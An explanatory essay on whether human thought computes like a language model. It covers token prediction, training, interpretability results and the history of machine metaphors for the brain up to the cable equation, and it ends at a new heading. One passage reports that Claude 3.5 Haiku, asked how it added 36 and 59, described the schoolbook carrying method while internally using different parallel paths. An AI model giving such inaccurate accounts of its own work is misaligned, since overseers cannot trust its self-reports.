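# Is human thinking the same kind of computation as a language model's prediction? The arguments, the evidence and the history of machine metaphors for the brain

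## What a language model does and what "the same kind of computation" could mean

Psychologists, linguists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether people think by the same kind of computation as large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then write new text.

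Elan Barenholtz, a cognitive scientist, thinks people probably learn language by prediction and feedback, as language models do. He argues in his newsletter that if predicting the next word is enough to master language, it seems unreasonable to suppose that humans use a completely different mechanism. In the University of Michigan's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, Richard Lewis and Chandra Sripada, who study the computational basis of the mind, describe more convergence between people and the new AI systems than one might expect. Valerio Capraro (2026) disagrees. In *LLMorphism*, he uses the title word for the belief that human cognition works like a language model, which he considers a bias. He also notes that dominant technologies, from hydraulics and machinery to the computer, have repeatedly supplied models of the mind. Many sceptics rest their whole case on that record.

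### How a model continues a sentence

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completed the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with an identifying number. The parts need not mean anything. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that represents the token inside the model. Training sets these numbers without anyone deciding what each one stands for, and tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

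The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network reworks each list separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues found activity inside the model that stood for Texas, a word the prompt does not contain. Together with the activity for "capital", it pushed the model towards "Austin". To check that this step mattered, they replaced the Texas activity with the California activity from a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also saw signs of a shortcut running alongside the two-step route, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about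 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The model uses the last list in the row to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, gives an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, where the output might be 0.01, 0.1 and 0.89. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

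A separate rule then picks one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random with weighted odds, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats on the longer text. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) emphasizes the difference between the distribution a model has learned and the particular sample a user reads. The model outputs the distribution, and the paragraph on the screen is one of many sequences the distribution allows. The model's adjustable numbers stay fixed while the program writes.

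### Training, and how to measure surprise

Those numbers start out random, and an untrained model gives every token about the same chance. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text. The backpropagation algorithm works out how to shift each number to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model with 16 billion adjustable numbers, pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens. Kimi K3, an open model that Kimi (2026) announced, has 2.8 trillion adjustable numbers.

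Counting how often phrases occur is not enough to predict text, because most reasonable sequences of words have rarely or never been written before. Williamson points out that when he wrote his notes, a Google search found no page with the phrase "tickled an echidna". A predictor still has to give such sequences sensible probabilities.

Developers score the predictions by surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came:

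surprisal = −log₂ p

A token with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits of surprisal, because 2³ = 8. One with probability 1/1024 carries 10, and one the model was certain of carries none. If the first two come one after the other, their probabilities multiply to 1/8192 and their surprisals add to 13 bits, an average of 6.5 per token. Pretraining reduces this average over the whole training text. (Programs generally use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) The average cannot reach zero, because even a perfect predictor of English would face some uncertainty about the next word. This remaining uncertainty is called entropy, a use of the word that goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication.

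Williamson compares two passages to illustrate how much a system must work out to predict text well. In the opening of Mary Everest Boole's *Philosophy and Fun of Algebra* (1909), a reader can only make reasonable guesses about the next word. In a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook, a reader who has followed the previous page can be nearly certain of a missing symbol. He concludes that anything very good at next-token prediction must have some sort of understanding. A sceptic could object to the word "understanding" and still accept the narrower point that the objective determines how a guess is scored but not how the system arrives at it.

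Pretraining is only the first stage. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions and good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and after that on people's judgements about which of several answers is better. Many add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The order varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the makers of the open model OLMo 2 put reinforcement learning last, while the makers of Apertus 1.5 put it before the training on people's judgements. Lin stresses that these stages change the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge, so they alter the predictor itself rather than filter its output. The slogan "just autocomplete" is therefore right about the first objective, but it leaves out much of the finished product, including the later training and the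 search tools or other software that a company connects to the model.

### The brain's parts

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, receive input from one another at junctions called synapses. Each input raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels down its output fibre and affects the next cells. Learning changes how strongly synapses pass on signals. In *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) estimated that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as neurons, whereas a conventional digital computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates. Brain tissue can form connections more easily because it can grow in three dimensions.

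### Four things a brain and a model could share

Marr's book also contains the scheme that most writers on this question now use. He held that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels, and his example was a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because, for instance, the order in which a customer puts goods on the counter should not change the bill. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and the procedure it uses to add them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure, such as wheels or transistors.

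His top level takes in two things that this dispute has to keep apart. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, equates it with behaviour, the mapping from inputs to outputs. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply it to the training objective. These differ, since a system can behave in ways its objective never mentions. So there are four senses in which brain and model could be "the same kind of computation":

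- They could have the same training objective, the quantity that learning improves.
- They could show the same input-output behaviour.
- They could take the same steps between input and output.
- They could run on the same physical mechanism.

Hardly anyone asserts the last of these. The argument is over the other three, and people slide between them easily.

That is a mistake because two machines can give the same answer by different steps. Marr observed that pocket calculators mostly work directly in decimal, while general-purpose computers convert to binary and back. To add 36 and 59, the decimal machine adds 6 and 9, writes 5, adds the carried 1 to 3 and 5, and gets 95. The binary machine adds 100100 to 111011, carries only in the leftmost column, and gets 1011111, which is 95 in binary.

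Language models add in yet other ways. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same sum to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two parallel paths, one that estimated the total at about 92 and one that computed the exact last digit, 5. Combining them gave 95. When asked afterwards how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests this is because a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written but has to find its own way of doing it.

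Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other models, which solved between 77 and 98 per cent of 10,000 such sums. In these models a number is like a position on several dials at once, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 places, together with a straight line for its size. To add 59 to 36 the model in effect turns the dials for 36 on by 59. On the dial with ten places that means starting at 6 and landing on 5. (Nikankin and colleagues, whose work they cite, argue instead for a collection of rules of thumb.)

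The other inferences fail as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention small networks trained on the same task, addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Some seem to have learned one procedure and some another, so a shared objective does not guarantee shared steps. Systems can also follow the same steps using different mechanisms. Marr's child with pencil and paper may follow the same procedure as the till, and two programmers built a machine out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that ran the standard unbeatable method for tic-tac-toe. A child who learned sums from a teacher's corrections can give the same answers as a model that learned them by predicting text, even though their objectives were different.

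For some purposes, only behaviour matters. Alan Turing proposed that we should call a machine's activity thinking if nobody can tell its responses from a person's. Sean Carroll, introducing Preposterous Universe's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), has no doubt that language models now pass this test. He then asks whether they think in the same way as humans, which the test was never meant to settle. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, thinks the models are often impressively fluent but tend to handle linguistic content differently from people.

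The levels are still related. Marr asked whether they were really independent and answered "Not really", because the choice of procedure depends on both the problem and the hardware. So evidence about one level can bear on claims about another without proving them. Errors are especially useful evidence, since different procedures tend to fail in different ways. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. Presumably this is because 30 appears more often in written text. The difference looks like an effect of the training objective on a task where word frequency should not matter.

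Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, discuss a thought experiment from the linguist Philip Resnik, in which aliens learn to produce human language by reading everything ever written. Resnik sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours, since sharks and dolphins both find prey but sharks do it by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from a shark they could take apart, and they are more confident than he is that systems facing the same problem converge on similar solutions. The disagreement depends on how many good ways there are of using language. Some tasks, such as arithmetic on small numbers, can be done in several ways. If there are very few good ways of using language, matching behaviour is strong evidence of matching steps.

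### Metaphor, model and literal claim

People who say "the brain is a language model" may also mean different sorts of things. Some may be using a metaphor, as someone does who apologises for "hallucinating" an appointment, and this commits them to almost nothing about neurons. A scientific model commits its user to more, because it represents some relations of the thing under study, leaves out the rest, and fails if its predictions fail. Futrell and Mahowald want language models used as model systems that suggest hypotheses about how a brain might learn grammar. Marr likewise described a formula, a piece of retina and a silicon chip as alike in their most general function, without supposing that the retina was a chip.

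The literal claim that the brain is a certain kind of machine can be stronger or weaker. Computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation, is one version. Capraro is right that it implies no special likeness to language models, since a payroll program also computes. The claim that human thinking is the same kind of computation as a language model's is much narrower. People usually infer "we think like them" from "they talk like us". Capraro considers that inference invalid, and the calculator example supports him. But his objection doesn't justify defining LLMorphism as a *biased* belief, because a bad inference can still have a true conclusion, and someone could reach the same belief from brain recordings or learning experiments.

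### The two arguments

The case for the likeness, at its most careful, does not start from fluent talk. It runs:

1. The brain computes.
2. Chance plays a part in its computation.
3. It learns by predicting what comes next and correcting its errors.
4. A language model also computes, makes use of chance, and learns by prediction.
5. So human thinking is the same kind of computation as a language model's.

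Even if premises 1 to 4 are true, the conclusion needs another premise, that sharing these properties makes two things the same kind of computation. A weather forecasting system can compute, use random variations, and improve by comparing its forecasts with the next day's weather, but few people would call it the same kind of thing as a mind. A defender of the argument has to say which of the four senses of "the same kind of computation" the conclusion uses, and then show that human thinking and a language model's prediction are alike in that sense.

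The reply from history runs:

1. Every age has compared the mind to its leading technology.
2. Each of those comparisons failed.
3. The language model is the leading technology of the present age.
4. So the comparison with the language model will fail too.

This is an argument from past cases, so it can at best make its conclusion probable. How probable depends on what "failed" means in premise 2. It could mean that people stopped using a metaphor, that a model gave wrong predictions, or that a literal claim turned out to be false. Only the last two would give much reason to doubt the present claim.

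## Fluids, clockwork, telegraphs and telephones as explanations of the brain

Descartes thought that a fluid runs through the nerves. A young Dutch anatomist tested this theory's predictions on frogs and found them false. Nobody refuted the comparison of the brain with a loom, because it predicted nothing. The comparison of a nerve fibre with a telegraph cable led to an equation that physiologists still use. Several of these theories covered only movement and sensation, not thinking.

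### Breath in the nerves

Greek physicians explained nerves by pneuma, a word for breath or moving air. In the third century BC, Erasistratus held that the lungs draw in air and the left side of the heart pumps it through the arteries, which he thought contained pneuma and no blood. In his account, some of the pneuma passes from the arteries around the brain into the nerves, which carry it to the muscles. It inflates a muscle, making it wider and therefore shorter, and this pulls on the limb. His books are lost, but David Leith reconstructs the theory from later reports, mostly by the physician Galen, in a chapter of Coughlin, Leith and Lewis's *The Concept of Pneuma after Aristotle* (2020).

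Erasistratus used the theory to explain paralysis. He thought apoplexy, a sudden collapse of the kind a stroke causes, happened when cold, thick phlegm filled the nerves and stopped the flow. Leith finds no sign that he also offered a theory of the soul.

Galen, in the second century AD, thought that the body refines inhaled air in stages. The lungs refine it first, and the heart and arteries then turn it into "vital" pneuma. The rete mirabile, a net of fine, looping arteries at the base of the brain, holds this pneuma back long enough to refine it further. The brain's hollow chambers, the ventricles, finish turning it into "psychic" pneuma, which fills the nerves. Galen argued by analogy that because the coiled vessels leading to the testes slowly change blood into semen, the more tightly coiled net in the brain must make something finer still. But people have no such net, and Galen had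 based his description on oxen. Elsewhere he wrote that most of the brain's air comes straight in through the nostrils, and that tying off the carotid arteries in the neck does little harm. Peter Singer suggests that the brain might combine air from both routes, though he admits that the passages are hard to reconcile.

Ctesibius of Alexandria, who lived in the same century as Erasistratus, invented a water organ and a water pump and perfected the first accurate water clock, according to EBSCO's *Ctesibius of Alexandria*. Historians have noticed that his force pump resembles Erasistratus's account of the heart, since both have valves that keep the flow going one way. Leith thinks the pump possibly influenced Erasistratus, and Vegetti, in *Galeno contro Erasistrato (e Aristotele)*, thinks the technology of the time probably did. *The Mechanics of the Heart in Antiquity* (2023) proposes the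 reverse, that knowledge of anatomy may have strongly influenced the engineers. All three argue mainly from the resemblance, so the link is an inference by modern scholars, and it concerns only the heart, not the nerves or the brain.

Greek medical writers sometimes openly used a device as a model. Lonie (1973), in *The Paradoxical Text "On the Heart"*, describes one who explained how fluids pass between the main organs using three vessels joined at the base by pipes, so that pouring liquid into one raises the level in the others. Hero of Alexandria's *Pneumatica* describes temple doors that open when someone lights a fire on the altar. Hero lived some three centuries after Erasistratus, so he could have influenced Galen but not Erasistratus. In the passages on psychic pneuma that Singer examines, though, Galen compares the brain with the testes and the breasts, not with machines.

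The idea of pneuma is also older than the devices. Anaximenes derived the whole cosmos from air in the sixth century BC, and Aristotle later gave pneuma a large part in explaining animal life. So the earliest item on the usual list of failed machine metaphors is at best only partly a machine metaphor.

### Descartes's fountains and Swammerdam's frogs

René Descartes explicitly compared the body to a machine. In *Treatise on the Human Being*, he asks the reader to imagine a body that is only "a statue or machine made of earth", which God has made as much like ours as possible. He wrote the book in the early 1630s but held it back after the Church condemned Galileo, and it came out in 1662, after his death.

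Descartes kept the older idea of animal spirits, which he described as a very fine wind or a pure flame that the heart distils from the blood. To explain how they move the body, he compared the body to the grottoes in the royal gardens, where water pressure moved statues and made them play instruments. The nerves were the pipes, the muscles and tendons were the engines and springs, the spirits were the water, the heart was its source, and the cavities of the brain were the pit from which the water was controlled. Objects that act on the senses were like visitors who set off the statues by stepping on hidden flagstones. If the visitors walked towards a bathing Diana, she hid in the reeds, and if they followed her, a Neptune came forward and threatened them with his trident.

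His example of a foot too close to a fire shows the mechanism at work:

1. The small, fast-moving parts of the fire push against the skin.
2. The skin pulls a thread that runs inside the nerve all the way to the brain.
3. The thread opens a pore in the wall of the brain's cavity.
4. Spirits flow from the cavity through the pore, into the nerve and down to the muscles.
5. The muscles fill out and shorten, and the foot draws back.

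This was the first clear account of what we now call a reflex, and the soul plays no part in it. Descartes placed the soul in the pineal gland, a small body near the middle of the brain, and compared the soul to the keeper in the control pit, who can start, stop or redirect the water. He also explained some of the mind mechanically, treating sensory images as patterns that the spirits trace on the gland and giving the machine a memory. But he left reasoning to the soul, so the hydraulic theory failed as an account of nerves and muscles, not of reasoning.

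Descartes's theory was precise enough to be proved wrong. If spirits have to come from the brain, a muscle cut off from the brain should not move. If the spirits inflate the muscle, its volume should grow when it contracts. Jan Swammerdam tested both predictions. In Paris in December 1664, he cut the heart out of a living frog, which went on swimming. When he removed the brain, the movement stopped, which fitted Descartes's theory. But when he stroked the cut ends of the nerves with his scalpel, the muscles contracted, although they were no longer connected to a brain. He later got the same result with a single thigh muscle and its attached nerve, a preparation that became standard and is still used in schools.

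Swammerdam tested whether a muscle swells when it contracts by sealing one in a glass vessel with a narrow tube. A drop of water in the tube would rise if the muscle swelled. He describes the experiments in *Proefnemingen van de particuliere beweeging der spieren in de kikvorsch* ("Experiments on the particular motion of the muscles in the frog"). He began with a whole frog heart, and the drop fell when the heart contracted and came back when it relaxed. With a thigh muscle, its nerve passing out through a small hole, the drop sank so little that he could hardly see it. Swammerdam trusted the heart result and blamed the small change in the thigh muscle on its loss of blood supply and opposing muscle. But the thigh muscle result was more accurate, because a contracting muscle keeps its volume. The drop probably fell in the heart experiment because the heart squeezed air trapped in its chambers.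 Neither experiment showed the rise that Descartes's theory required.

The theory still survived for decades. Swammerdam's full account only appeared in the 1730s, more than fifty years after he died. Giovanni Borelli, writing around 1680, agreed that something like a shake passes down the nerve but kept a nerve fluid that helped to inflate the muscle. Herman Boerhaave, the physician who edited Swammerdam's book, knew the experiments well but dismissed the criticism. Part of the reason must be that Swammerdam had no definite alternative. He compared a nerve signal to a tap on one end of a long beam, which reaches the other end almost at once without any wood travelling. This was closer to the truth than Descartes's theory in one respect, since a nerve signal travels as a chain of local events, but nobody could think of an experiment to do with it. People could work out what to measure from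 Descartes's theory, even though it was wrong, and the idea of the reflex came from it.

### Clocks, automata and Leibniz's mill

Descartes ends his treatise by saying that the body's functions follow from the arrangement of its organs, just as a clock's movements follow from its weights and wheels. Thomas Hobbes began *Leviathan* (1651) by comparing the heart to a spring, the nerves to strings and the joints to wheels. Later in the book he claimed that reasoning is nothing but adding and subtracting, done with names in place of numbers. Hobbes thus treated reason, which Descartes had attributed to the soul, as a mechanical operation, although he had no mechanism that could perform it. His claim about reasoning lasted longer than the comparison with clockwork, and the computer gave it a much more exact form.

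Comparing the brain to clockwork mainly gave anatomists a method. Cowles (2020), in *Peak Brain*, quotes Nicolaus Steno, who held that since the brain is a machine, the only way to understand it is to take it apart and see what the pieces do separately and together. That is sound advice whether or not a brain resembles a clock. The mechanical picture was much less useful as a theory of what happens inside the head. Cobb (2021), in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*, traces the word "impression" to the idea that a stimulus presses its shape into the brain. He concludes that such ideas lasted a long time without any evidence.

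Eighteenth-century automata made the comparison with clockwork look stronger than it was. In 1738 Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a life-sized automaton in Paris that played the flute using some of the same steps as a person. Bellows blew air through its lips, and its lips, tongue and fingers moved to shape the notes. His mechanical duck, which followed in 1739, ate grain and then produced droppings. It imitated only the outward behaviour of digestion, because Vaucanson had loaded the droppings beforehand.

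Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, argued in *Man a Machine*, published in Leiden at the end of 1747, that humans are machines without the soul Descartes had given them. He argued that thinking depends on the state of the body, because fever, opium, coffee and hunger all change what a person thinks. He also collected cases of living parts that move by themselves, such as frog hearts that keep beating after removal and muscles that contract when pricked. He called the human body a machine that winds its own springs, and he thought Vaucanson's work showed that a talking machine might be possible.

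La Mettrie had good evidence that living matter moves without a soul, but poor evidence that it works like clockwork. One of his examples was the freshwater polyp. The naturalist Abraham Trembley had recently cut polyps into pieces, and each piece grew into a whole animal, which the pieces of a clock can't do. By 1747 "machine" had come to mean little more than "physical thing that works without a soul", and no experiment on nerves could have refuted the claim that people were machines in that sense. The specific image of springs and wheels faded because it didn't suggest anything for physiologists to look for in a nerve.

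Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz had already objected to the whole enterprise. His argument in the *Monadology* (1714) runs:

1. Suppose that the structure of some machine enabled it to think, feel and perceive.
2. Enlarge it, keeping all the proportions, until a person can walk into it as into a mill.
3. The visitor will find only parts that push on one another.
4. Nothing in this pushing explains a perception.
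5. So perception must belong to a simple substance, something without parts, and not to a machine.

The weak point is the step from 3 to 4. A visitor inside an enlarged cash register would also see only wheels turning other wheels, but the register adds, and a visitor who learned which wheel positions stand for which digits could work that out. Failing to notice a function while walking among the parts therefore does not show that the parts don't perform it. Leibniz was well placed to see this, having designed a calculating machine.

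Leibniz could reply that perception differs from addition. A visitor who knows what the wheels stand for can work out the sum, but it is much less clear what the visitor would have to learn to explain the taste of coffee. Philosophers still disagree about whether learning more about the parts will close this gap. Even if Leibniz is right that it can never close, step 5 doesn't follow, because our inability to explain how a machine perceives would not prove that it doesn't. The argument also applies equally to brains, since someone inside an enlarged brain would find only cells passing chemicals to one another. It therefore cannot show that brains do something machines can't, unless one adds, as Leibniz did, that a simple substance is present in the one case and missing in the other.

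### Telegraph wires

In the 1780s Luigi Galvani, an Italian physician, found that electricity makes the legs of a dead frog kick. The Scientist's *Animal Electricity, circa 1781* describes how he ran a wire from the nerves towards the sky during a thunderstorm and saw the legs twitch at each flash of lightning. He concluded that animals make their own electricity. His model was the Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores electric charge on its two sides and releases it when a conductor joins them. According to the Whipple Museum's *Frogs and Animal Electricity*, he pictured nerve and muscle as the two sides of such a jar, and an animal as containing a whole set of jars. His critic Alessandro Volta thought the electricity in some of the experiments came from contact between two different metals, and in 1800 he used that principle to build the first battery. Volta was right about the metals, but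 nerves and muscles do produce electricity, as Galvani thought. In 1848 Emil du Bois-Reymond measured a current in an active frog nerve with a sensitive galvanometer, an instrument whose needle moves when current flows. In about 1865 his pupil Julius Bernstein made the first recordings of how the signal rises and falls, as Schuetze (1983) recounts.

By then the electric telegraph had arrived, and people compared it with the nervous system. Cobb quotes the inventor Alfred Smee, who wrote in 1850 that animals really have "electro-telegraphic communication in the nervous system", while other writers called the telegraph the nervous system of the country. The comparison appealed partly because both seemed to carry signals almost instantly.

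Hermann von Helmholtz found that signals travel far more slowly in nerves than in telegraph wires. In January 1850 he reported an experiment on frogs, using a technique from physics that had been used to time bullets. He closed two electric circuits at the same moment. One gave the nerve a shock, and the other sent a current through a galvanometer. When the muscle twitched it broke the galvanometer circuit, and he worked out how long the current had flowed from how far the needle had swung. He then shocked the nerve at a point further from the muscle and measured again. The muscle took the same time to contract in both cases, so the difference came from the extra stretch of nerve. With nerves 50 to 60 millimetres long he got differences of 0.0014 to 0.0020 seconds. These figures give a speed between 25 and about 43 metres per second, which is comparable to a train's, while a telegraph signal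 covers thousands of kilometres in a second.

The same year, Helmholtz tried to measure the speed of nerve signals in people. He gave subjects a weak shock to the skin and asked them to respond with a hand or the teeth as quickly as possible, which took between 0.12 and 0.20 seconds on average, depending on the person. He calculated a speed of 62.1 metres per second by comparing shocks to the big toe and the base of the spine, and 61.0 by comparing the finger and the neck. Other laboratories got much lower figures. Adolphe Hirsch, an astronomer in Neuchâtel, found about 34 metres per second with a precision clock borrowed from the owner of a telegraph factory, and Franciscus Donders and Johan Jacob de Jaager in Utrecht found about 26. The method depends on small differences between much longer reaction times, which vary with attention and fatigue, as Helmholtz admitted.

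The comparison with the telegraph helped Helmholtz think through the experiment. He divided the reaction into three stages, in which a signal travels along the sensory nerves, the brain perceives and wills, and a message travels to the muscles. He put the middle stage at about a tenth of a second. His measurement then showed that the signal was not an ordinary current in a wire, but what it was remained an open question for a century.

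In 1863 Helmholtz used telegraph wires to argue that the excitation in every nerve is of one kind. A wire carries the same kind of current whether the apparatus at its end sends a dispatch, rings a bell, explodes a mine or moves a magnet. In the same way, he argued, nervous excitation produces movement in one place and a sensation of light or sound in another because the nerves end in different organs. Cobb presents this as a departure from Johannes Müller, Helmholtz's teacher, but Helmholtz compared it with a step that Müller had already taken. Müller had observed that light, pressure and electricity all produce a sensation of light when they act on the eye, so the kind of sensation depends on the nerve that is stimulated rather than on the stimulus.

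If all nerve fibres carry the same kind of signal, pitch has to depend on which fibre in the ear responds. Helmholtz therefore proposed that the cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, contains thousands of small elastic parts, each tuned to its own note like a piano string. Starting from a count of about 4,500 arch-shaped fibres, he set aside 300 for notes outside the musical range, which left 600 for each of seven octaves, or 50 to a semitone. Later work showed that the parts do not vibrate like separate strings, and that the timing of nerve signals also carries information about pitch. But different places along the cochlea do respond best to different frequencies, and physiologists still hold that nerve fibres share one basic kind of signal.

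In 1894 the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal described a nerve cell as an apparatus. Its branching input fibres and cell body receive current, its long output fibre transmits it, and the branches at the end of that fibre distribute it. He thought contact between two cells was like the splicing of two telegraph wires. But he rejected the telegraph as a model of the whole brain, because brains improve with practice, above all while they are developing. No one can add a line or a junction to a fixed network, "a kind of grid composed of telegraph wires". His objection has held up, since any account of the brain as a network has to include how its connections change.

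### Switchboards, looms and wiring diagrams

Operators at a telephone exchange could connect any caller to any other. In *Matter and Memory* (1896), the French philosopher Henri Bergson called the brain "a kind of central telephonic exchange", whose job is to let communication through or to delay it. He meant the comparison to limit the brain's role. An exchange adds nothing to the calls that pass through it, and Bergson thought the brain likewise links incoming stimulation to possible movements without producing perceptions or storing memories. Quoting him as a thinker who took the mind for a telephone exchange therefore misrepresents his view.

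Comparing the brain to a telephone exchange explained how the same touch can lead to different actions on different occasions, which fixed wiring could not. It did not explain what selects the connections. Descartes's comparison of the body to fountains had needed a keeper to control the water, and a manual exchange needs an operator. An automatic exchange needs no operator, but the caller still selects the connection by dialling. In both kinds of exchange, the selection that the theory should explain happens outside the device. The exchange was also a poor description of nerve tissue. Cobb notes that a switchboard lacks even simple feedback loops. Charles Sherrington, the British physiologist who named the synapse, found that the spinal cord actively inhibits one muscle while the opposing muscle contracts. A nerve cell's response depends on the balance of its inputs, but an operator connects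 a call without weighing it against others.

In *Man on His Nature* (1940), Sherrington famously pictured the waking brain as an "enchanted loom" on which flashing shuttles weave patterns that always mean something and never last. The image conveys that brain activity is spread out and keeps changing, but it led to no predictions, and nobody ever disproved it. Neither his experiments on reflexes nor any other result in neuroscience depended on it.

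The telephone and telegraph left a more durable term, the "wiring diagram". In 1922 the Harvard psychologist Leonard Troland asked for a wiring diagram of the path from the eye to the brain, and biologists have since drawn diagrams of this kind. Eric Kandel traced the nerve connections that make the sea slug *Aplysia* pull in its gill, and used the diagram to explain the reflex. In 1986 a group in Sydney Brenner's laboratory published the wiring of the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 nerve cells.

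But a map of connections predicts behaviour poorly by itself. A circuit of about thirty cells in the lobster's stomach can produce very different rhythms, and different circuits can produce the same rhythm. When worms at the same stage of life starve, their synapses change in different ways. Anaesthesia changes the patterns of activity in a human brain but not its physical connections. The map leaves out how strongly each connection acts at a given moment and which chemicals are adjusting it.

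In 1974 the psychologist Stuart Sutherland went further, arguing that even a complete diagram of the brain, with the exact probability of transmission at every synapse, would let us simulate a brain but not understand it. Cobb treats this as a modern version of Leibniz's mill. I would separate the two problems, because the lobster is puzzling even if we leave consciousness aside. Researchers lack a theory of how its parts produce the rhythm, and they can work on that with thirty cells.

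### From undersea cables to the nerve fibre

The most successful of these borrowings began as an engineering problem. In the 1850s companies were planning a telegraph cable under the Atlantic, but signals in long underwater cables arrived late and spread out over time. A submarine cable has a copper core surrounded by insulation, with salt water outside. The core and the water act like the two sides of a Leyden jar, so each stretch of cable has to charge up before much of the signal reaches the next. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out the mathematics in 1855 by adapting Joseph Fourier's theory of how heat spreads along a metal bar.

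A nerve fibre has a similar build. It has a salty core, a thin membrane that conducts badly, and salty fluid outside. Around 1900 physiologists such as Ludimar Hermann and Jan Hoorweg applied Thomson's approach to it. Let V be the voltage across the membrane, measured from its resting value, at distance x along the fibre and time t. The current along the core depends on how steeply the voltage falls and on the core's resistance per unit length, rᵢ:

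current = −(1/rᵢ) ∂V/∂x

Where this current gets smaller along the fibre, the difference has gone into the membrane. Some of it charges the membrane, whose capacitance per unit length is c, and some leaks through the membrane's resistance r:

(1/rᵢ) ∂²V/∂x² = c ∂V/∂t + V/r

Multiplying by r gives the usual form of the cable equation:

λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V, with λ = √(r/rᵢ) and τ = rc

If the leak is negligible, as in a well-insulated cable, the delay grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length quadruples the delay. In a nerve the leak matters a great deal. If one point is held at a steady voltage V₀, the voltage at distance x settles at V₀e^(−x/λ), where λ is a few millimetres at most in many fibres. If λ is 2 millimetres, the voltage 10 millimetres away is e⁻⁵ of V₀, or about 0.7 per cent, and nothing detectable would be left by the end of a leg nerve. So a nerve cannot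 be only a cable, because it has to boost the signal on the way.

Alan Hodgkin showed in 1937 that a nerve nevertheless conducts partly like a cable. He blocked a short stretch of frog nerve so that the impulse could not pass, and found that a small voltage still spread beyond the block, faded with distance as it would in a cable, and made the nerve there easier to excite. So current from an active stretch runs ahead and sets off the next one. Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley then worked out how the nerve boosts the signal, using the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is about half a millimetre thick. They used an electronic circuit to hold the membrane at a chosen voltage and measured the current that flowed. They found that a rise in voltage first lets sodium into the fibre, which raises the voltage further, and then lets potassium out, which brings it down again.

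In their 1952 theory the simple leak V/r gives way to three currents:

g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) + g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) + g_L (V − E_L)

Here g_Na, g_K and g_L are the membrane's maximum conductances for sodium, potassium and everything else, and each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current is zero. The variables m, h and n range from 0 to 1, change with voltage and time, and describe how far the sodium and potassium routes are open. The left-hand side of the cable equation and the charging term are unchanged.

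They had fitted these quantities to measurements of membrane held at one voltage along its whole length, so no impulse was travelling. By putting the currents into the cable equation, they could therefore predict an impulse's speed from data that didn't include it. Huxley did the sums on a hand-cranked calculator and got 18.8 metres per second. They had measured 21.2 in the fibre.

Thomson applied a relation between quantities from the study of heat to cables, and physiologists then applied it to nerves, changing the part that did not fit. They did not have to believe that a nerve is a telegraph line, just as Thomson did not have to believe that a cable is a hot iron bar. The equation describes only how an impulse travels along a fibre, and it would be the same whether the impulse was part of a thought or a twitch.

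It does explain why Helmholtz's frog nerve fibres, though far thinner than the squid's, carried signals at least as fast. Frog fibres have a fatty wrapping called myelin, which reduces both the leak and the charge the membrane stores, and the fibre renews the impulse only at gaps in the wrapping a millimetre or two apart. Between the gaps the fibre works much as Thomson's cable does.

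## The computer and the artificial neuron

The computer's inventors had a description of a person doing sums and a simplified description of a nerve cell to work from, whereas nobody designed the Atlantic cable to resemble a nerve. Psychologists and physiologists then used the computer to describe the mind and the brain.

### A person with squared paper

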